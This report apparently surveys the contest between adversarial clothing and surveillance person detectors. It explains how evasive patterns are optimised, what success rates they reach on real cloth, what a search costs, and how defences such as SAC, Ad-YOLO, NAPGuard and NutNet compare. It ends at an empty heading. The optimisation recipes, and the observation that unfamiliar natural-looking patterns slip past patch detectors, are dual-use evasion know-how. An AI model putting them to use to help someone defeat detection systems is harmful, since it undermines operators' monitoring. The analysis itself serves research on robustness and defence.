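# Adversarial clothing and the retraining of detectors: who gains over time in visual surveillance

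## What the cameras do and what the clothing attacks

Adversarial clothing has a pattern that someone has computed, or claims to have computed, to make vision software fail on the person wearing it. The pattern may be confined to one spot, such as a print on the chest (an adversarial patch), or cover most of the garment so that it works from several angles (an adversarial texture). Hats, spectacle frames and face masks can carry such patterns too. The idea comes from the finding that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can lead a neural network to a wrong answer, which *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) dates to 2014. Two years later, researchers printed such images and photographed them with a phone, and a classifier still got a large share of them wrong. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé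 (2019) hid people from a popular person detector with a printed square about 40 cm across.

Whoever runs the cameras can retrain the software on patterns that beat it, and whoever designs the patterns can then compute new ones against the retrained software. The question is which side gains as this cycle repeats. In this report, "the wearer" includes the designer of the pattern, and "the operator" means whoever runs the cameras together with the supplier who trains the software.

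### From a video frame to a name

When a camera in a station hall captures a frame, a person detector first draws a box around each person and gives each box a confidence score. A tracker then links these boxes to the ones in earlier frames, so that each person has one continuous path. Identification comes last, and it can use the face or general appearance, such as clothes and build. For faces, the system finds the face, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares that list with stored ones. Matching by general appearance lets the system pick up the same person on another camera without needing a name.

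Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, describe roughly this chain, with thermal cameras added at many low-light sites, and note that person detection is often its first stage. A miss there can leave the later stages with nothing to process. But they also warn that if the detector misses someone in one frame and the system recovers the identity later, the wearer may have gained very little.

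### Boxes, scores and the threshold

YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, belongs to a family of fast detectors called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell. Each box has a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and a score for every class of object, including "person". An image of 640 by 640 pixels therefore yields 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 candidates. Faster R-CNN, another design that recurs in these experiments, uses one network to propose boxes that probably hold something and a second to classify their contents.

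Most of the 2,000 boxes are useless, and two filters remove them. The first, the confidence threshold, discards every box that scores below a number the operator chooses; Thys and colleagues used 0.4. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, such as coat stands detected as people, but also causes the system to miss more people. The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several overlap on the same person.

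The threshold makes the wearer's job easier, since a score just under it counts the same as zero. The duplicate boxes make it harder, because if a pattern defeats one box, the duplicate filter keeps a different one, as Wu, Lim and colleagues point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). To hide the wearer, the pattern has to defeat every box on that person at once, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

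That is feasible largely because the boxes aren't independent. One network computes all their scores from the same pixels, and a print in the middle of the torso falls inside nearly every box that fits the body. The designer can also search for a pattern that lowers all the scores together, as Wu and colleagues did. When they mapped YOLOv2's scores across an image, the scores had dropped wherever a person carried the pattern.

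How much does this achieve? Thys and colleagues pasted their best patch digitally onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs, and the share of people that YOLOv2 found dropped to 26%. A patch of random noise left it at 87%, so merely covering part of the body explains little of the drop. (The starting figure was 100% by construction, because they took the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the truth.)

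Clothing can also hide a person by making the detector label the box around them as something else. *VFACamou* (2026) counts this as a success. Thys and colleagues saw it happen with a patch that came out looking like a teddy bear, when the detector's teddy-bear class outscored its person class. This approach was the weaker one in their tests, where patches that attacked only the class score left 78% of people detected.

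### Three things a wearer might want to hide

A wearer of adversarial clothing may want to stop software from detecting a person, finding a face, or matching the face to the right name. Different algorithms do these jobs, and there is no particular reason to expect a pattern computed against one to work on another. Press stories tend to present these garments as a way to become invisible to face recognition. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* does too, but the patterns it describes make software mistake people for animals, which is a failure of a different program.

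The chest prints described so far target person detection. CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs that the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010, targeted face detection. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the designs reversed the light and dark areas on which the Viola-Jones face detector, then widely used, relied. Software that finds no face has nothing to recognise, but Harvey complains that writers keep conflating detection with recognition. His later textile print scattered decoy faces around the real one, and he states in *HyperFace* that it will not make anyone invisible to face recognition.

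Attacks on identification are usually worn on or near the face. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) lists printed spectacle frames, a patch on a hat and a patterned face mask, and treats them separately from the patches that hide people from an object detector. A T-shirt printed with a photograph of someone else's face can also be used to attack identification. But *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) explains that if the face detector scores the real face much higher than the printed one, the system will probably discard the print before comparing any faces.

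For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a writer walked past a consumer security camera that sends a phone alert when it detects a human. Garments from two brands got her past it without an alert, but they failed against another program that estimates body pose. Glasses designed to interfere with infrared face mapping did not prevent an alert, though they defeated the face recognition on her iPhone. A test with one person and one camera can't establish success rates, but it does show that evading one program implies little about evading another.

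The Italian brand Cap_able, whose knitwear often features in stories about face recognition, tests its designs on the object detector YOLO. According to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, the face-recognition company NtechLab says its technology works anyway. NtechLab has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a sweater leaves the face uncovered.

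Whether a sweater that hides the body from the person detector also hides the face depends on how the operator has connected the stages. If the system looks for faces only inside the boxes that the person detector draws, it also misses the face of anyone the detector misses. If it searches the whole frame for faces, the sweater doesn't hide the face. The wearer usually can't tell from the street which method the system uses.

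### Two ways to keep score

Researchers measure success mainly by attack success rate (ASR) and average precision (AP), and the two can disagree badly.

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of images in which the detector fails to find the wearer. They first discard all boxes below the confidence threshold. The detector has found the wearer if the area shared by any remaining box and the wearer's true outline box is more than half the area the two cover together.

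Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera records ten frames of the same wearer. In five frames the detector puts no box on the wearer. In the other five it does, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It also draws two boxes around things that are not people, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds the wearer in three of the ten frames, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 70%. At a threshold of 0.1, it finds the wearer in five, so the ASR falls to 50% even though the garment is the same, but the detector also produces a second false alarm. Hu and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice of threshold by averaging the ASR over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.

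Average precision (AP) needs no threshold. It ranks all seven boxes by score and, at each correct box, takes the precision, which is the share of boxes up to that point in the ranking that are correct.

| Score | What the box is on | Correct boxes so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | the wearer | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | the wearer | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | a coat stand | 2 of 3 | |
| 0.6 | the wearer | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
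| 0.4 | the wearer | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | a shadow | 4 of 6 | |
| 0.2 | the wearer | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |

The five precisions add up to 4.26. Dividing this by ten, the number of frames with a wearer, gives an AP of about 43%. Some benchmarks smooth the precisions first, which changes the figure slightly. The operator benefits from a high AP and the wearer from a high ASR.

AP depends only on the order of the scores. If a pattern lowers the wearer's score from 0.9 to 0.3 in all ten frames and the detector produces no false boxes, the AP is 100%. At a threshold of 0.5, the ASR is also 100%. Something similar happened when Hu and colleagues filmed people turning in a circle in clothes that carried the patch of Thys and colleagues. The AP stayed at 99.5%, although by ASR the patch did have an effect while the wearer faced the camera. The all-over texture designed by Hu and colleagues did well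 on both measures against YOLOv2, with an AP of 36% and an average ASR of 74%, compared with an ASR of 9% for a texture of random colours.

Headline figures should therefore be reported with their test conditions. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% at most viewing angles for its camouflage clothing, and close to zero for ordinary camouflage. The comparison is useful, but that rate describes one set of test conditions, and a different detector or threshold could change it.

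### What the wearer knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the pattern designer has the detector's weights (the millions of numbers learned in training) and can compute exactly how each change to the pattern will move the scores. A designer without the weights is limited to a black-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the terms by how much the attacker knows about the whole system, including its training data, with a range of "gray-box" cases in between. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they assume the attacker knows so little, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

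Without the detector's weights, a designer can compute a pattern against another model and hope that it transfers. Wu and colleagues measured transfer by pasting patches onto people in photographs. A patch computed against YOLOv2 cut that model's AP from 64% to 11%, and cut the AP of a Faster R-CNN model from 82% to 22%. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. A patch computed against one Faster R-CNN model lowered YOLOv3's AP to 58%, but a plain grey rectangle lowered it to 66%. Thys and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both describe the transfer of their own patterns as weak, so a wearer cannot count on a pattern transferring well.

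In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues also trained a new copy of YOLOv2 from scratch and tested the old patch on it. The patch cut the AP from 63% to 7.5%, a slightly worse result for the operator than with the original weights. Retraining alone seems to achieve nothing. For it to help, the training has to include something about the patterns.

### What each side can change

The operator can retrain the model, change its detection threshold with a single setting, replace it entirely, add a thermal camera, or combine evidence from many frames instead of judging each alone. Replacing the model defeated CV Dazzle, which was designed to evade the Viola-Jones detector. CV Dazzle's designer, Harvey, estimates that security systems switched from Viola-Jones to neural networks sometime between 2013 and 2016. Since 2016, he has advised against wearing his first five designs.

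The wearer can change only the next garment. A pattern already on cloth stays as it is, whatever happens to the software.

The contest looks lopsided in the operator's favour, and designers often talk as if it were. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, says in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* that her garments cannot stay effective forever. Bluewin's *These clothes are meant to protect us from total surveillance* warns that a software update might leave the buyer with just a colourful sweater. This is probably right about any particular sweater, but it doesn't consider how designers could respond to the update.

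Clothing designers can also retrain their patterns. Thys and colleagues made their patch by freezing the detector's weights and adjusting the patch's pixels until the detection scores dropped. An operator who retrains on known patterns uses much the same mathematical procedure, but freezes the pixels and adjusts the weights until the scores rise again. The operator can also compute new patterns during training to harden the model against them in advance. A designer who obtains the hardened model can then optimize a new pattern against it, but the set-up doesn't determine beforehand how well that pattern will work.

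## How an evasive pattern is computed

The search for a pattern starts with random colours and a set of photographs of people. In each round, a program pastes the current pattern onto the people, runs the detector on the altered photographs and reads the scores of the boxes around the people. It then works backwards through the network's arithmetic to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would reduce those scores, and adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that would. After enough rounds, the scores stop falling.

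The photographs do not need hand labels. Thys and colleagues first ran the detector on the unaltered photographs and used the boxes it produced to decide where to paste the patch.

### The quantity to minimise

A pattern that works on a screen may fail once someone prints it, wears it and walks past a camera. Designers therefore build these difficulties into the quantity that the program minimises. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, give a version that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

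minimise over δ: (1/M) · Σᵢ E_t [ f(xᵢ, δ, t) ] + λ · TV(δ)

Here δ is the pattern, x₁ to x_M are the training images, and t is a random change to the pattern's appearance, such as a rotation or a crease. The resulting detection score is f, and E_t is its average over the random changes. TV measures how rough the pattern is, and λ sets the weight given to roughness.

The score f must reduce many boxes to one number. Xu and colleagues take the highest "person" score among the boxes that overlap the wearer, because a single remaining box is enough for a detection. They also set a floor below which lowering a box's score brings no further benefit, so the program works on the boxes still above it. Other designers average the scores or use the score of the box that fits the wearer best.

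Changing f also adapts the method to new kinds of software. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies a similar objective to vision-language models, which can locate a person in response to a written request. The program minimises the probability that the model assigns to the correct box. The paper uses only digital patches, so it gives no evidence about printed ones.

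Averaging over random changes, known as expectation over transformation, keeps the program from settling on a pattern that works under only one condition. In an invented example, the detector gives the wearer of one pattern a score of 0.1 when standing straight and 0.9 when leaning, while the wearer of a second pattern scores 0.3 in both postures. The first pattern works better on upright people, but it averages 0.5 over both postures, against 0.3 for the second. At a threshold of 0.4, only the second hides the wearer in both. A program can't try every possible change, so it draws some at random in each round. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees either way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added random noise.

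Total variation adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It is low for broad areas of colour and high for speckle, which a camera a few metres away tends to blur. When Xu and colleagues lowered λ, the weight given to smoothness, from 3 to 1, their pattern hid the wearer in more frames digitally (82%, up from 74%) but in fewer on a real T-shirt (51%, down from 57%).

Printing changes colours too. Thys and colleagues added a third term to their objective to penalise each pixel for its distance from the nearest printable colour. Xu and colleagues thought this penalty was too hard to weight correctly, so they predicted the printed colours instead. They printed a chart of 960 colours on a T-shirt, photographed it with a phone and fitted a formula that converts each digital colour into the one the camera records. The program applies this formula to the pattern before running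 the detector. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) restricts the palette to printable colours from the start, so it needs no penalty.

Rotation and scaling may be enough for a rigid board, but a shirt also creases. To model this, Xu and colleagues filmed people moving in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They estimated how the rest of the shirt moved with a thin plate spline, a formula that bends an image smoothly so that chosen points land in chosen places. The program applied random bends of this kind during the search, which raised the success rate on real T-shirts from 37% to 57%.

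### From a board to a T-shirt

Thys and colleagues had a person hold their printed patch in front of the body, and did not model cloth. They provide video footage and remark that the patch seems to work quite well if the person holds it in the correct position, but they give no success rate for a real camera.

Xu and colleagues recorded 24 videos, indoors and outdoors, of two or three people walking, one of them wearing their adversarial T-shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57% of frames on average, compared with 18% when a T-shirt of the same style carried the earlier patch by Thys and colleagues.

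This was a reasonably fair comparison, since Xu and colleagues recomputed the earlier patch at the same size and on their own training videos. Their own pattern still reached 37% without the cloth model of creases, so about half of the improvement must come from other changes, such as the colour formula or the different score. Their high confidence threshold of 0.7 helps the wearer, but at that setting the detector still found more than 97% of people in normal clothing.

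Success also varied widely around the average. It was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. In a separate test of posture, it was 63% for someone running on the spot and 32% for someone sitting, whose body covered part of the print. The T-shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from straight ahead, but much less well at 30 degrees. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer pick up the pattern clearly. The T-shirt might therefore work for only a small part of the wearer's walk past a fixed corridor camera.

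### Textures that work from several sides

Repeating a chest print all over a garment doesn't fully solve the problem of viewing angle, because the camera then records fragments of several copies. Hu and colleagues measured this loss in digital tests, using the patch designed by Thys and colleagues. The complete patch lowered YOLOv2's AP to 35%, but pieces cut at random from a surface tiled with the same patch lowered it only to 83%.

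In 2022 they addressed this with AdvTexture, a method that searches for a texture in which a piece cut from anywhere would work. They first trained a small network that turns random numbers into a pattern. The network applies the same operation at every position, so it can produce a sheet of any size with the same statistical character throughout. They then searched for the best block of input numbers, treating its left edge as joined to its right and its top to its bottom, so that copies of the block tile without a seam. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered the AP to 36%, almost as far as the complete patch had.

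In the tests on real cloth, three people turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a camera. Averaged over the nine thresholds, the attack success rate was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt. The T-shirt figure is for indoor recordings and drops to 74% with outdoor ones. The T-shirt hid its wearer almost completely from the front and back, but worked less well from the side, where less of the fabric faces the camera. At 7 metres, its success rate was 26%.

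Hu and colleagues' result for YOLOv3 depends on an adjustment that an operator would have no reason to make. YOLOv3 has separate branches for large, medium and small objects, and the researchers suspected that their texture mainly attacked the medium one. The people in their videos were outside that branch's size range, so the researchers shrank the frames by half before running the detector, and measured an attack success rate of 70%.

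### Camouflage computed on a simulated body

AdvTexture is also conspicuous to people. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvCaT, a pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. Several of AdvTexture's designers also worked on AdvCaT. The pattern uses a few fixed colours, each with a set of movable points, and every spot on the cloth tends to take the colour of the nearest point. The program mostly moves these points instead of changing each pixel freely. It can also adjust some of the randomness in the choice of colours. The more of this adjustment the designers allowed, the better the pattern evaded detectors and the less it looked like camouflage.

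Ninety-three people rated pictures of T-shirts for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7. The AdvCaT pattern scored 4.89, significantly higher than five other adversarial patterns and close to the two ordinary shirts, which scored 5.05 and 6.08.

To compute the pattern, the researchers dressed a digital figure in a T-shirt and trousers and rendered it from all sides against photographs of real places. The program favoured viewing angles from which the detector still found the figure, and it bent both the cloth and the body at random. When three actors wore real clothes with the pattern, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 86% of frames. It missed the wearer in 19% of frames when the pattern was computed without the bending, and in 0% when the clothes had random camouflage. Modelling the movement of cloth thus mattered even more here than for Xu and colleagues' T-shirt.

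Hu, Chu and colleagues also cast doubt on some earlier success rates. In the AdvTexture tests, a box counted as a detection only if its overlap with the person's true box was more than half. A box that is far too large fails this test, although it is still strong evidence that someone is there. In digital tests against Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture had an attack success rate of 99.98% under this rule, but 21.73% when an overlap of one tenth was enough. AdvCaT stayed above 99% under both rules.

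This doesn't show how far AdvTexture's results on real cloth would fall, and AdvCaT's designers had a stake in the comparison. But the looser rule seems right for an operator who wants an alarm when anyone enters a yard and doesn't need an exact outline.

### AdvTiles and the figure of 86.2%

*AdvTiles*, from August 2026, builds its camouflage from 76 small tiles. The program adjusts the shapes within the tiles while also choosing a tile for each place on the garment. Because each place gets exactly one tile, the program can't improve that choice through small adjustments. It instead keeps a probability for every tile, draws the garment with the tile that ranks highest, and then corrects the probabilities as though the garment had been a blend of tiles. The training images show a digital figure wearing the pattern in sun and rain, at dusk and at night.

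The main result is an average attack success rate of 86.2% "across multiple detectors". The designers tested ten detectors, including Faster R-CNN, four versions of YOLO up to YOLO26 from 2026, and two transformer-based detectors. They don't state which of the ten the average covers. The figure probably comes from digital tests, because they describe their experiments across detectors as digital.

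The most detailed comparison is also digital and covers only YOLOv5. AdvTiles had an ASR of 97.5%, AdvCaT 73.6% and random camouflage 12.8%. ASR also depends on the viewing angle. In another digital test, with the figure side-on, AdvTiles reached 96% and random camouflage 49%. The detector often missed this figure from the side anyway, so the AdvTiles pattern accounts for only part of the 96%. The rates above 90% on real cloth were reported without an average, the name of the detector or the number of wearers.

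Success on real cloth appears to rise steadily over the years, but the tests changed along with the garments.

| Garment | Detector | Success on real cloth | Confidence threshold | Overlap that counts as a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 57% | 0.7 | not stated |
| AdvTexture T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 74% | average over 0.1 to 0.9 | more than 0.5 |
| AdvCaT T-shirt and trousers | Faster R-CNN | 86% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
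| AdvTiles clothing | not stated | above 90% at most angles | not stated | not stated |

These rows indicate that designers went from a shirt that worked about half the time, and only from near the front, to outfits that work from most sides at short range. They don't establish a rate of progress. In at least the first three rows, the designers had full access to the detector. How well such patterns work against a detector the designer has never had is a separate question.

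### Why a larger area helps

Some of this improvement comes from covering more of the body. The AdvTiles paper tested five older patterns against YOLOv5, first as published and then repeated over all of the clothing. The patch of Thys and colleagues went from 12.6%, no better than random camouflage, to 62.1%. AdvTexture went from 39.1% to 96.9%, and the other three gained between 25 and 53 percentage points. Tiled AdvTexture came within a point of AdvTiles, which suggests that the main advantage of AdvTiles in this test is that it looks more like normal clothing.

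A larger area helps partly because some of the pattern faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. It also gives the designer control over more of the pixels the detector uses to compute its scores, and so more combinations to search. The tiling test mixes many viewing angles, so it can't separate the two effects.

More freedom in designing the pattern can also make the search harder. When Hu and colleagues optimised a single large square directly, without AdvTexture's repeating structure, random pieces of a square 300 pixels wide lowered YOLOv2's AP to 61%, but pieces of a square 900 pixels wide lowered it only to 86%. The gain from a whole outfit therefore depends on keeping the search manageable, for example with a repeating block, a few movable points or a fixed collection of tiles.

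### What one new pattern costs

None of these designers reports a cost, but some of their figures allow an estimate. AdvTiles took about 71.5 seconds for each pass through its training images and 800 passes for the full search, or about 16 hours in total. Its main text doesn't name the hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Assuming a suitable card rents for $1 an hour, a 16-hour search would cost $16.

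The amount of computation varies widely between methods. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* uses 500 passes over 1,324 images, or about 660,000 images in all. The total is about 1.9 million for AdvTiles and about 7.3 million for Xu and colleagues, who use 5,000 passes over 1,469 video frames. At the speed of AdvTiles, the smallest of these searches would take about five hours and the largest about two and a half days, or about $5 and $60 at the assumed price. These are rough estimates, because speed depends on the detector and on how the program draws the clothing.

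Those sums cover one successful search. The final AdvTiles design followed trials of several tile sizes and several numbers of tiles. If a new detector required ten searches of 16 hours each, they would occupy one card for about a week and cost $160.

The garment may well cost more than the computing. Hu and colleagues had their texture printed on polyester and hired a professional tailor to make the clothes. Zhou and colleagues also printed, cut and sewed theirs. Neither group states the cost, but in most rich countries even a few hours of a tailor's time would exceed the price of a short search.

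The first pattern takes much more work than later ones. Xu and colleagues had to film 40 videos for their model of creases, and AdvCaT's designers printed and photographed 729 colours on cloth. Someone also has to write the software, although Thys and colleagues made theirs public. A designer can reuse nearly all of this after the operator changes the detector, as long as the printer and fabric stay the same. The designer then runs the same procedure with the new detector, even one with defences of the kind that *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) examines. Any number of people can use the pattern from one search, but each of them needs a new garment.

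## Teaching the software to recognise known patterns

When a new pattern starts to defeat a person detector, the simplest way to retrain it is to add that pattern to the training images. The operator collects examples of the pattern, pastes them onto people in ordinary photographs and continues the training. The photographs already have correct boxes around the people, so nobody has to label them again.

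Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, retrained YOLOv2 in three rounds. In each round they used the method of Thys and colleagues to compute patches against the current version, then added them to the training photographs. They then attacked every version with a new patch computed against it. Under these attacks, the AP for people was 34% with the original YOLOv2 and 59%, 56% and 62% with the three retrained versions. Retraining lowered AP on clean images by only one or two points. It clearly helped even against patches that were not in the training set, but nearly all of the gain came in the first round.

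Ji and colleagues call this adversarial training, but they kept their patches fixed while the weights changed. The term usually means computing new patches at every training step.

Each retraining took four days on four graphics cards, and each patch took one day on one card. At the $1 per card-hour assumed earlier, the operator spends about $380 and the designer $24. But a supplier can send one retrained model to all its customers.

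### An extra class for the pattern

Ji and colleagues got a better result by teaching the detector to recognise the patch as a separate class of object. For each box, their original YOLOv2 produces 25 numbers: four for position and size, one for objectness, and a score for each of 20 classes. Their modified version, Ad-YOLO, adds a 26th number, the score for a "patch" class. The rest of the network keeps its structure, so Ad-YOLO runs at almost the same speed.

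To train Ad-YOLO, the researchers needed a varied collection of patches. They attacked the original YOLOv2 and the three retrained versions five times each, from different random starting points, and saved ten patches from each attack, for a total of 200. They pasted 160 of these onto people in photographs, labelled both the person and the patch, and trained Ad-YOLO on these images together with ordinary photographs.

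A new patch computed against Ad-YOLO lowered its AP for people from 87% to 80%, while the same kind of attack lowered YOLOv2's from 88% to 34%. The result fits Ji and colleagues' reasoning that YOLOv2 detects two overlapping objects well, so it should be able to find both a patch and the person behind it. But they designed the attack only to lower the objectness score, and one that also targeted the new class might have done more damage.

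Ad-YOLO was also nearly as accurate against the 40 patches left out of training, with an AP of 78% on new photographs, compared with 79% for the training patches. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 200 patches came from 20 runs of one attack method, and Ji and colleagues observed that patches computed against the same model resembled each other.

### Blacking the pattern out

The operator can also remove the pattern before the person detector runs. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, SAC, that does this without changing the detector. A small network marks every pixel that probably belongs to a patch. A second program turns the marked area into a complete shape, and SAC then blacks out that shape and passes the image to the detector.

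The tidying program assumes that the patch is a square. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch measures 100 by 100 pixels and the program allows for errors of 20%, or 2,000 pixels. It tries the square in every position, keeps each position where the square and the marked area disagree on no more than 2,000 pixels, and blacks out all the squares it has kept. If the segmenter made no more than 2,000 errors, the true square is among those kept, so the whole patch is blacked out. When the size is unknown, the program tries several sizes.

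Liu and colleagues trained the segmenter on 55,000 images with patches computed beforehand, and then on new patches computed against the segmenter itself. They tested each part of the method on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with attacks that targeted the whole system. Without a defence, the AP averaged over all object classes was 14%. A segmenter trained only on the fixed images raised it by less than five points, to 19%. Training on new patches raised it to 40.5%, and the tidying program raised it to 44%, compared with 49% on clean images. On aerial photographs the gains were more even, with the same three steps raising AP from 5% to 11%, 15% and then 22%.

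After SAC blacks out a print on the chest, the detector can still use the wearer's head and legs, but blacking out a pattern that covers a whole outfit also hides most of the wearer.

### Other clues to a pattern

SAC and Ad-YOLO learn from examples of patches. So does NAPGuard, a separate object detector that draws boxes around patches and pays special attention to those that resemble natural pictures. Other methods rely on clues that don't come from a list of patches:

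- NutNet learns what clean images look like. Its autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, learns to rebuild only clean content, so a patch gives itself away by coming out wrong.
- Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where the pixel values are unusually hard to predict. It then completes the shape of the area and fills it in from the surrounding pixels.
- PAD combines two clues. A patch usually has little to do with its surroundings, so neighbouring areas give little information about it. It also tends to differ in image quality, so it changes by a different amount when a program compresses the image again.

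*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns these two clues into a map of suspicious areas. A general-purpose model then outlines every region in the image, and PAD blacks out each region at least half inside the suspicious areas.

### Eleven defences on the same images

Designers had tested their defences with different attacks, settings and patch positions, which made the results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, therefore tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to compute 94 patches, and pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, making 94,000 images. Most of the patches were white-box attacks meant to hide people.

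Without a defence, the mean AP for people was 31%. NutNet raised it to 77%, and PAD and NAPGuard to 76%. On clean images the undefended detectors averaged 93%, so the best defence recovered about three quarters of the AP lost to the patches. The table shows the methods described so far. Its lowest values come from this main comparison, which left out two patterns designed for clothing. In a separate test with those two patterns, AP fell as low as 4% with SAC and 8% with Ad-YOLO.

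| Defence | Mean AP with patches | Lowest AP in the main comparison | AP on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 93% | 0.04 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63% | 27% | 93% | 0.06 s |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 93% | 0.46 s |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 89% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | 91% | about 30 s |
| Jedi | 59% | 19% | 88% | 3.4 s |

Zheng and colleagues used Ad-YOLO differently from Ji and colleagues. They used its "patch" class to find patches, blacked these out and ran another detector on the result.

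The three best defences work on different principles, so the averages don't show whether it is better to train on a list of known patterns or do without one. The defences differ more clearly in running time. At 25 frames a second, a defence has 0.04 seconds to check each frame. NutNet could check about every other frame, and NAPGuard about two frames a second. PAD would need more than a day to process one hour of video from one camera, even if it checked only one frame a second.

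NAPGuard matched the true outlines of the patches best by a wide margin, but attacks succeeded least often against detectors protected by NutNet, which was only average at matching outlines. An operator choosing between products should therefore compare how many people each whole system still detects rather than how accurately it locates the patches.

Two of the 11 defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, come with a mathematical guarantee for patches within fixed limits, such as a maximum size and number. Zheng and colleagues tested these two separately, under conditions within those limits. The two defences had an AP between 68% and 71%, while NutNet and NAPGuard stayed above 80%. The guarantee may still be useful for small patches, but a patterned outfit can easily exceed the limits.

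### Patterns missing from the list

Zheng and colleagues also retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own images. To test how well the training generalised, they left out two designs made for clothing, the patch by Wu and colleagues and the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues. The test used both designs as flat digital patches, not on cloth.

| AP before and after retraining | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
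|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Wu and colleagues | 4% → 71% | 18% → 22% | 52% → 73% |
| T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues | 34% → 64% | 8% → 38% | 50% → 71% |

Across these two designs and five that were in the training set, AP rose by an average of 15.09 points. The average rise was about 10 points for the designs in the training set and 29 for the two left out. But the omitted designs started much lower, and their average AP after retraining was still only 57%, compared with 78% for the others.

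Training the software on more patterns therefore also helps it recognise patterns it hasn't seen, if the training patterns are varied enough. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on an older collection of 60 printed patches, its average precision on the two designs left out of training fell by eight or nine points.

Accuracy also depends on the photographs. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard's patch detection and found an AP of 99% on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs used in NAPGuard's training, but only 43% to 58% on four other collections. NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch. The paper mainly presents a new attack, so the attack's designers had an interest in seeing defences fail, but the drop is large.

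### Why a picture of a dog gets past

Defences are bad at finding patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog. In a test by Jing and colleagues, SAC found all the noise-like patches and about a third of those designed by Thys and colleagues. For five of the six natural-looking patches, it found at most 1.3% of instances, and for the sixth it found 30%. PAD found between 31% and 81% of the natural-looking patches, although its own designers ran the test.

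Researchers had usually thought that defences miss natural-looking patches because the patches' fine detail (small, sharp changes in the image) blends in better with the rest of the photograph. Zheng and colleagues measured the amount of fine detail and found little difference between natural-looking patches and the others. They then compared the patches using the features that a standard image network extracts. In those features, the noisy-looking patches tended to lie close together, and the natural-looking ones further away. If this explains the misses, a defence trained on noisy patches fails to detect a natural-looking patch, such as the dog, because that patch differs from the training examples.

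The similarity scores alone are fairly weak evidence, since they only show a correlation. Retraining is a better test. When the training images included the dog patches, the AP with NAPGuard rose from 79% to 85% for one kind and from 71% to 86% for another, although the patches had the same fine detail as before.

AdvTexture, the clothing texture by Hu and colleagues, also supports the explanation. The version computed against YOLOv2 lies far from the other patches, although it doesn't look natural. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that, with NAPGuard in place, AP was 47% for this texture and 68% for the patch by Thys and colleagues. A designer can therefore get past a list of known patterns with any pattern that is unfamiliar enough.

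Getting past the patch finder doesn't necessarily hide the wearer. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, AP without any defence was already 73% and 71% with the two dog patches, compared with 34% to 44% with three noisier designs. NAPGuard barely helped against one of the dog patches, but AP still ended up at 74%, the same as for the patch by Thys and colleagues with NAPGuard applied. For these natural-looking patches, evading the defence was partly a trade-off against attack strength.

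### Printed patches and attacks on the defence

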